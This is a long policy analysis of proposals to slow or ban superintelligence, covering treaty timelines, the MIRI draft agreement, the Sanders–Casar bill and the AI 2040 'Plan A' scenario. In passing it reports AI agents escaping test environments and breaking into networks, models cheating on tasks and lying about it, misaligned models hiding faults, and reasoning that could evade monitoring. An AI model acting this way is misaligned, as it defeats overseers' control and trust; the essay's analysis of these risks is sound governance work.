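Suppose growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency each contributed one unit to AI progress before. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total from two to four requires algorithmic efficiency to grow three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times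 as productive. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises the estimate to around ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to confirm the calculation, but METR (2026) had found in May that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to judge such effects accurately. The calculation also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour matters more, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

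OpenAI measured how often its agents completed whole research tasks without help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity because research has many bottlenecks. Anthropic likewise said that its engineers' eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

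Judgement may be one of those bottlenecks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks without an automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If AI remains poor at choosing what to research, full automation could arrive later than the recent trend implies.

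### Two conclusions from a short forecast

People who want immediate action assume that AI could automate its own research within about three years. They argue that progress would then be so rapid that governments would have little time between a clear warning and the danger, and that some of the harm would be irreversible. Since laws and inspections take time to prepare, they say governments must start before the evidence is conclusive. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* rejects smaller first steps for this reason, arguing that the situation is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late.

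The argument depends more on how quickly serious danger would follow the automation of research than on when that automation happens. If the gap were several years, governments could wait for a trigger before acting, even if the automation came in 2027. The argument supports starting soon, but does not establish which measure to start with. Erdil agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a workable plan, but thinks it is too early to pause.

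The opposite argument accepts the same short forecast but holds that a treaty begun now would arrive too late, because rival powers take years to negotiate one. Governments and companies can act at home within months, so they should concentrate on what they control, such as supervising domestic developers, protecting models from theft or staying ahead of rivals. Part of Christiano's advice also needs no treaty. He wants AI companies to pause algorithmic work until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligent system and the companies could no longer risk slowing down.

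Past arms-control treaties give some idea of whether there is time.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | About 5 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | About 5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | About 17 years |
| START | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | About 12 years |
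| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Under 2 years |

If talks began in December 2026 and moved as fast as those for New START, an American–Russian agreement on nuclear weapons, a treaty would be in force by late 2028. At the pace of the test ban, it would be in force around the end of 2031, and at the pace of the original START, around 2039. If superintelligence comes in 2027, even the fastest of these is too slow. Patel's forecast of 2030 leaves time only for a treaty completed as quickly as New START, while Erdil's median of 2040 leaves time for any of these treaties except one that takes as long as the chemical weapons treaty did.

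New START is an optimistic model for AI because its negotiators could build on START's definitions and about fifteen years of inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise relied on an existing inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, but AI has no such body. The table also includes only talks that succeeded.

The test ban gives more support to people who want to negotiate. Talks stalled for years, largely because of political disagreement and disputes over inspections rather than drafting. In July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished in under two weeks after setting aside underground tests, the hardest kind to verify. The three countries had also stopped testing without a treaty in late 1958, while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Informal restraint can therefore begin quickly, but it may not last.

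This history supports the claim that a full treaty would probably miss a 2027 deadline, but national measures alone may not be enough. If the threat is loss of control, an American rule leaves Chinese developers free to cause the same disaster, and a race to stay ahead could make both sides less careful. Governments can adopt domestic rules while they negotiate a treaty. Erdil and Kokotajlo have different forecasts but agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed.

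### When the forecast may be wrong by a decade

Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 or 2040 could both be ten years too early, but only the 2040 forecast could be ten years too late, because 2020 has already passed. Governments that expect to have plenty of time are therefore the most exposed to superintelligence arriving sooner than they expect. A government that trusted the 2040 forecast and negotiated at the pace of START would have no treaty if superintelligence arrived in 2030.

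Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes that nothing decisive can happen in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case events take longer. A strategy that relies entirely on a future treaty has the first flaw, and an emergency pause with nothing prepared to follow it has the second.

Some measures are worthwhile under very different forecasts. Suppose a measure's expected benefit is proportional to the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Moving from Kokotajlo's 50% to Erdil's 20% then cuts the benefit by 60%. A measure worth ten times its cost at 50% is still worth four times its cost at 20%, but one worth twice its cost at 50% is worth only 0.8 times its cost at 20%. Disagreement about dates therefore matters most for expensive measures, such as halting all frontier training. It is a weaker reason to delay cheap preparations that take a long time, such as training inspectors,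 securing models and opening talks.

Governments can start those preparations now and attach the expensive restrictions to capability triggers, perhaps with a limit on the rate of progress in case a trigger goes unnoticed. Anthropic's experience shows that it can be hard to tell whether a trigger has been reached. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A framework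 that relies on such a threshold has to settle in advance who interprets the measurements and whether development may continue while it is unclear if the threshold has been crossed.

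## Banning superintelligence until it is safe

A warning threshold lets developers continue until somebody shows that they have crossed it. Supporters of a ban would reverse that default, so nobody could work towards superintelligence until there was good reason to think it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 makes this demand in one sentence. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international treaty. Three longer proposals set out what governments would forbid and how they would enforce it.

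### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024, proposes a three-phase plan to prevent human extinction caused by AI that people cannot control. In the first phase, Safety, countries pass laws that stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, they create international institutions so that these laws survive geopolitical rivalry and rogue projects. In the third, Flourishing, scientists develop powerful AI that stays under human control.

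During the Safety phase, governments would forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its computing environment, and AI whose abilities developers cannot bound in advance. Licences would limit how generally capable the remaining systems could become. Under these rules, officials would not have to recognise superintelligence when it appeared.

These prohibitions would be much more disruptive now than in 2024, because AI already does a substantial part of the research at leading companies and OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment.

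ControlAI asks for 20 years because the later phases of its plan require states to build institutions that rivals will trust, and scientists to learn how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design. Counted from the plan's publication, the 20 years end in 2044, four years after Erdil's median forecast for full automation. That is generous if the aim is to last beyond the forecast dates, but nobody knows whether the science will take ten years or fifty.

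### The MIRI agreement

In November 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a ban with numerical limits that inspectors could check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

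Under the draft, countries would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring, and people could keep using existing models.

The upper limit is low by current standards, since GPT-4 used about 21 times as much compute in early 2023. Scher and colleagues chose it cautiously because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms to keep making models of a given size more capable, which would gradually weaken any fixed limit.

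A limit this low requires inspectors to track small groups of chips as well as large data centres. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three days. A hundred of the same chips would need about 290 days, but a patient government or company could wait that long. The coalition would therefore locate existing AI chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Monitors would then check whether each facility was running existing models or training new ones.

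Counting operations does not catch a developer who gets more from each one, so the draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training large models on widely scattered hardware. Inspectors would enforce these limits partly by interviewing researchers.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, but each country would also gather its own evidence because neither trusts the other. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, members could restrict its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions and deny visas. As a last resort, they could disrupt a dangerous AI project in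 that country.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The agreement could also create openings for authoritarian control, though they think the present course carries more of that risk. They include a staged version that builds up to the full agreement, whereas *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* rejects smaller first steps.

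### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and introduced the bill on September 23. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

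The Sanders bill would permanently ban any AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and any AI that could devise a way to destroy or disempower humanity and then act on it (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A company could break the law by building either kind, even if it never released it.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first proposed a wider definition. Their summary, released as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released Astra on the day they announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might count as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that matches people at most tasks. Under the first wording, a court might have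 had to decide whether a product already on sale was an illegal superintelligence. A system could still meet the later, narrower definition without far exceeding the best humans.

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing it and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

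This pause starts at ten times MIRI's upper limit, so it would allow some models that the MIRI agreement would forbid.

| A new model the size of | Training compute (FLOP) | Forbidden by the MIRI agreement | Covered by the Act's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

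The pause could also end without any progress on control. If Congress quickly funded and staffed the department, and the department wrote its rules, development could resume under licence even if scientists understood advanced AI no better than before. The ban on superintelligence would remain until a later Congress repealed it.

### Whether the Act would outlaw present systems

The most far-reaching part of the bill may be its ban on "precursor" traits. It defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The list also covers helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying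 the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that this would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. Evidence from both the sponsors and the companies supports the charge. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by GovAI, a research organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into a hardened test network without human help, though only with its cyber safeguards off. Read literally, the word "possess" might also cover anyone who has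 downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The pause does apply only to systems above a certain size, but his statement does not explain how the ban on precursor traits would work. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden trait. This could work for knowledge about weapons. Removing a model's ability to speed up AI research while leaving it useful for other programming seems much harder, because both draw on the same skills.

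Supporters could also accept the consequence and argue that present systems are already too dangerous. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office, the sponsors justified the bill by citing the summer's break-ins by AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Banning systems of that kind would be consistent with their reasoning. But voters who like the idea of banning a future technology may not want to lose a current one.

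Criminal liability makes the wording more important. People could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", and Reason noted that reckless violations would count, not just intentional ones. Developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance, but they often learn what it can do only after training it. MIRI's compute limits therefore give them clearer notice of what is illegal. The limits are also cruder, since they would forbid a large harmless model and allow a small dangerous one that nobody had identified in time.

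### The argument for prohibition

The three proposals differ in their legal machinery but rest on much the same argument:

1. Superintelligence may be impossible to control, and people might never recover from losing control of it.
2. One developer anywhere is enough to cause a global disaster.
3. Nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe.
4. Everyone therefore has to stop until somebody can.

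The conclusion depends on two further assumptions: that a halt would be less harmful than the danger it prevents, and that governments could bring one about. Many critics accept some of the premises but reject one of these assumptions.

MIRI's researchers defend the first premise in most detail. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that these will very probably be the wrong ones. Its evidence for rapid improvement includes Go, where within a year AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to the best players. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a weak guide to how fast AI would improve at politics or war.

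The claim about wrong goals rests on the fact that developers cannot write the goal they want into a model, because training sets its weights automatically. They therefore have to judge the model by its behaviour, which may change in situations that training did not cover. Bensinger and colleagues conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, the expected outcome is human extinction.

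One can support a ban without believing that catastrophe is likely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk is far too high to accept, because nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is reasonable, but engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from the records of its pumps and valves, while the figures for AI are opinions about something that has never happened.

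### The benefits that a ban would give up

Opponents argue that delaying AI also harms people. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology-policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". It cited faster medical breakthroughs, scientific research, higher productivity and lower costs for families as benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, but they would keep existing models available, so the loss would be the additional benefits of more capable models.

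Whether a delay saves lives overall depends on how many deaths superintelligence could prevent. Suppose a delay cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%. With eight billion people alive, it saves an expected 0.09 × 8 billion, or 720 million, lives. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a delay of more than 12 years would lose more lives than it saved. If it could prevent one death in ten, the break-even point would be 120 years. ControlAI's 20-year delay would therefore save lives overall in the second case but not in the first.

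This calculation leaves out future generations, and anyone who counts them will accept a much longer delay. It also assumes that scientists will make progress on control during the ban, and the case for a long ban depends on that progress. If the ban ended after 20 years with the risk still at 10%, the world would have given up the benefits and gained very little safety.

### Countries that refuse to stop

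These proposals are so demanding because of the second premise. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might take the nearest Chinese company around six months to catch up. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. By this reasoning, the Act alone could delay superintelligence only briefly. Its sponsors want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would take effect whether or not other countries joined.

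Roll Call reported that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory pause without such an agreement. Casar answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not address foreign competitors.

MIRI argues that a coalition including both the United States and China could bring in almost every other country. Members would share security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and holdouts would face sanctions. This is more plausible because frontier training needs thousands of chips that few companies can make. A small country cut off from that supply would struggle to build superintelligence with current methods.

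A determined state with nuclear weapons would be harder to stop. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, and an attempt to disrupt a nuclear power's AI project could start the war the coalition wanted to avoid. If the United States or China broke the agreement, there would be no authority above the Executive Council to enforce it. Enforcement looks plausible against most countries, but it depends on those two continuing to want the halt.

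### Research and free expression

The third premise is that companies cannot make superintelligence safe through testing. Many people who accept that it could be dangerous still think they can. Scher and colleagues point out that developers cannot yet stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from cheating on tasks and lying about it. They expect more capable systems to be harder to control, and they think regulators understand the problem no better than the companies do. Christiano's proposed pause falls short of a ban on superintelligence, but Mowshowitz reported that it would also last until safety had progressed, with great improvements in security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend).

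In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) arrives at a ban by ruling out the alternatives. He argues that the other plans he has seen would end with AI in charge of the world, involve something worse, or collapse. Not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids these outcomes and is not at least as doomed. Critics can object that a ban might also collapse.

A halt could also slow the safety research needed to end it. Some researchers want to study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, since weaker ones may not show it. MIRI's team would leave existing models available and restrict only research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. The boundary will often be unclear, because a method that makes training more reliable can make a model both safer and more capable. Whoever decides such cases under this agreement would have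 good reason to be strict.

Restricting ideas also raises a legal problem, because an algorithm can fit in a short paper and American courts are reluctant to stop people from publishing. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The order offers some precedent for secrecy in extreme cases, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, which shows how easily secrecy can fail.

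A newer difficulty is that automated research could make secret projects harder to detect. MIRI's plan relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which work when a secret project needs many people. GovAI estimates that thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. If AI agents did most of that work, a handful of people could run a project and keep it secret. The agents would still need chips, so inspectors would have to rely more on finding them.

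### Political prospects

The usual objection to a ban is that no government will agree to it. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He had just announced that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", so he was describing a race over all of AI. Senator Sanders's bill was also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It has not passed, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

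The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group and natural ally of the sponsors, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach a deal that each side could enforce and verify.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They want a text ready in case leaders change their minds, since negotiators in a crisis will have little time to write one. There are some signs of wider support. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Act, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that, on the day the sponsors introduced it, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. *If Anyone Builds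 It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name argued for a halt, lists admirers of the book as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. Praising a book is a much smaller commitment than voting for a treaty, but the range of admirers suggests that the issue does not yet divide people neatly by party.

In November 2026, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he hoped would be easier to pass than the Act and thought some Republicans might support. The bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that Reason found the Act uses only once and never defines. A definition broad enough to restrict what companies do now would face the same objection as the Act's precursor ban.

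## A verified US–China slowdown

A domestic ban on recursive self-improvement would leave foreign developers free to pursue it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China both ban runaway self-improvement and check each other's compliance. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario, call this course Plan A. They present it as a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements. Lawfare describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", or testing a policy by spelling out how it might work in practice.

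*Plan A* is a recommendation, whereas the group's earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that American leaders make only good decisions because the authors wrote them that way, while other governments follow their own interests. The scenario can therefore test whether a deal would hold together, but it isn't evidence that an American president would offer one.

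### The dangers and the deal

The plan responds to versions of all five threat models. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo ranked loss of control as the greatest danger of a race, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment and misuse by terrorists or criminals. He thinks people would more likely than not lose control, because new kinds of AI would arrive before anyone understood the previous ones. He worries less about misuse, except with biological weapons, because he expects defenders will usually have better AI than attackers.

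In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the new president proposes a deal to China. The two governments first order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check the factories. Most of the chips already in use are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records help inspectors trace the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors expect the governments to find 98.5% of all existing chips. The chips then go into licensed data centres that both sides can monitor.

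Each country still regulates its own companies, but both apply the same ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same pace. Other countries with large AI programmes or a role in making chips join over a year or two.

Developers also have to publish their research. They keep customers' conversations private, but post running logs from the data centres that train models, including each model's design and alignment methods. They keep the weights secret so that terrorists cannot download a model and strip out its safeguards. Publication lets companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, which makes it harder for one company or state to monopolise the best AI. It also allows outside scientists and business rivals to spot a dangerous experiment within hours, whereas an inspector might not visit for a month.

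Plan A would let computing power keep growing while algorithms improve slowly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of its authors, gives two main reasons. A hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a building full of chips. Plentiful chips also let developers accept a "safety tax", the extra computing power a safer method needs. For example, today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which people can monitor. A model that reasoned only in internal numbers might be more efficient but much harder to supervise. Under the deal, both countries could ban that design and use more computing power to reach the same level of ability.

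More chips would also make a renewed race faster if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo gave the example of countries that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 but, with the chips they had added since, might be only a month away in 2033. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began. One method is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. A cruder method is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada. If relations broke down, each country could seize the other's data centres, and the owners would probably wreck the chips before leaving. Both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, without firing missiles at each other's territory.

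### From 2030 to 2040

Growth is slower than in an unrestrained race, but the economy is still growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments later agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. In 2033 the United States starts paying each citizen a dividend of $25,000 a year. The dividend rises with the supply of computing power and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

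In the mid-2030s, developers reach AI that matches the top human experts in every profession, and the United States and China pause development at that level. They use enormous numbers of these systems to work on alignment in guarded data centres, where AI from other companies and countries monitors them. Superintelligence follows in 2040 if the work succeeds, but the pause can continue indefinitely if it doesn't.

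The growth figures depend on the group's own economic model. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog advised its forecasters to ask robot designers and construction engineers for timelines. The restrictions could work with much slower growth, but the plan would then lose some of its appeal, because Alexander promotes it to people who dislike slowdowns by promising faster growth than they expect without a slowdown.

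### Why about ten years

Kokotajlo thinks a few months is too short to solve alignment, and that a year probably is too. A capable misaligned model might hide its faults until nobody could correct them, so developers can't rely on finding and fixing problems as they appear. They may also have to abandon a design and start again several times. He doubts that human researchers could finish in ten years on their own. With a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, he thinks the work could plausibly take a few years.

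The first argument against a much longer slowdown is that politics could end the deal. One of the supplements estimates a 50% chance that the deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.7% a year, so a one-year deal would have a 93% chance of lasting and a thirty-year deal would have a 12.5% chance. The risk might fall as both economies came to depend on the deal. But Alexander points out that New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

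A long slowdown would also give a hidden project more time. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, until a few scattered supercomputers might be enough to train a dangerous system. Kokotajlo admits that he chose ten years partly because it is a round number, though he recalls that the group's modelling gave a similar optimum. He would extend the pause if alignment research went badly, and shorten it if the research went well and the next American government seemed likely to leave the deal.

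How people use a slowdown may matter more than how long it lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the danger more than a badly run ten-year one. The post gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if they slow AI for ten years with crude compute caps alone, and 20% if nobody slows down.

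The 95% applies only if the deal lasts. If half of such deals failed and left the world with the original 20% chance, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 58%. These numbers are one person's guesses. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, and has compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

### The fallback plans

The scenario includes shorter stories about four other courses, which suit different political conditions.

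| Plan | When it might be chosen | What the United States does |
|---|---|---|
| A: the deal | Both governments accept inspection | Slows AI jointly with China for about ten years |
| S: shut it all down | Public opposition to AI is strong enough to stop it | Agrees with other countries to create no new AI, but keeps existing models |
| B: slow down and obstruct | Talks fail and Washington will risk a confrontation | Uses its lead for safety and sabotages Chinese AI |
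| C: burn the lead | Talks fail and Washington wants some safeguards | Slows down by a few months at most |
| D: default | Washington puts winning first | Races to automate AI research |

In the stories for Plans B, C and D, talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. An American president who rejects inspections at home would therefore have to choose among these fallback plans, even if China were willing to sign an agreement.

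Plan C can gain only as much time as the American lead allows. Plan B tries to gain more by holding China back, at a greater risk of war. Plan S resembles the ban proposals, and Kokotajlo recommends it to anyone who doubts that regulators can recognise dangerous research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* ranks Plan S below Plan A because a shutdown could collapse just as easily, and the world would have learned less about controlling advanced AI in the meantime.

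### Whether the two governments would accept it

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China are the ones the US is least likely to accept. Under those terms, China would gain American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. China would see a deal that kept the US decisively ahead as containment.

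Kokotajlo replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but lock in some of its lead in computing power, and that negotiators could adjust the balance. This makes a bargain possible, but it may not satisfy China. Once both countries have the same algorithms, computing power largely determines who has the stronger AI, so the remaining US lead in computing power would matter more than before.

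He also doubts that China's leaders would want a deal now, because they probably don't take loss of control seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to change their minds if incidents like the Hugging Face break-in frighten them, or if they conclude they cannot catch up. But he thinks the United States may be harder to persuade, because a country in the lead is more likely to think things are going well.

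A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion objected that the scenario treats China as a single actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese citizens rich might still reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would decide whether to sign. Another participant answered that losing the race to America would threaten those leaders more, but that is persuasive only if they believe they are losing.

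Smuggling could prevent a deal that both governments want. If China does not know where all its smuggled chips are, it cannot show them all to American inspectors, who may then suspect a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore thinks America should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

Some Americans would object to the monitoring itself. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog found "real-time universal monitoring of all compute" by the American and Chinese governments at least as frightening as superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that the rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections as other industries do. This is a good reply for ordinary computer users, but the plan would eventually give a foreign rival a switch that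 can turn off the regulated equipment, which those other industries do not have to accept.

### Enforcing the deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half of a deal, because it describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing power and threaten to destroy it but includes no procedure for making decisions together. Kokotajlo expects the governments to settle most disputes through ordinary diplomacy, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, much like American and Soviet staff during the Second World War. He imagines a Chinese company developing AI that learns continuously on the job, which could make existing alignment methods fail. The published logs alarm American experts, but the Chinese regulator sees no problem. Washington might then threaten tariffs, and would destroy computing power only if far more frightened.

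The threat to destroy a rival's data centres may not be credible. The researcher Tom Davidson pointed out that a country under nuclear attack has little reason to hold back, whereas a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. A country that cheated might gamble that nobody would accept that loss. Kokotajlo wants the loss to be large so that governments don't use the threat in trade disputes, and he concedes that they might fail to act against a danger that seemed moderate.

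The problem would get worse over time. By 2036, most Americans in the scenario have no job and live on a dividend that depends on computing power, most of it built since the deal. To punish China, the president would have to cut off voters' income when AI was more dangerous than ever. The threat is therefore most believable in the first few years, although it would be needed more later.

### Whether a secret project could win

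The authors assume that either country might cheat. In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese government hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. The supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The authors calculate that a project with so little computing power would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage.

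The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project stays hidden and wins at under 10%, and concludes that attempting one would not be worthwhile. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a figure of around 20%, but that includes cases where the project only comes close enough to force the other countries to respond. The post describes a breakdown of the deal as the bigger risk.

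One reader of the blog replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America down even if the secret project failed. This objection undermines the conclusion that nobody would try, but it doesn't make the project more likely to succeed. The motive also gives China a reason to comply, because keeping to the deal would be enough to slow America down, and China would put that gain at risk if inspectors discovered a hidden data centre.

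Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears secret projects should worry even more about an open race. If a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, the leading companies could do it within months using the rest. His argument supports making a deal, but it does not show that the deal should include publishing research that cheats could use.

### Whether open research would help dangerous discoveries

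*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much each of three levels of openness would help a secret project and how much useful safety information it would give the outside world.

| Research rule | AI progress a secret project could use | Safety information available to the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Show them to isolated auditors, who release redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
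| Keep auditors isolated, with almost no communication | 7% | 0% |

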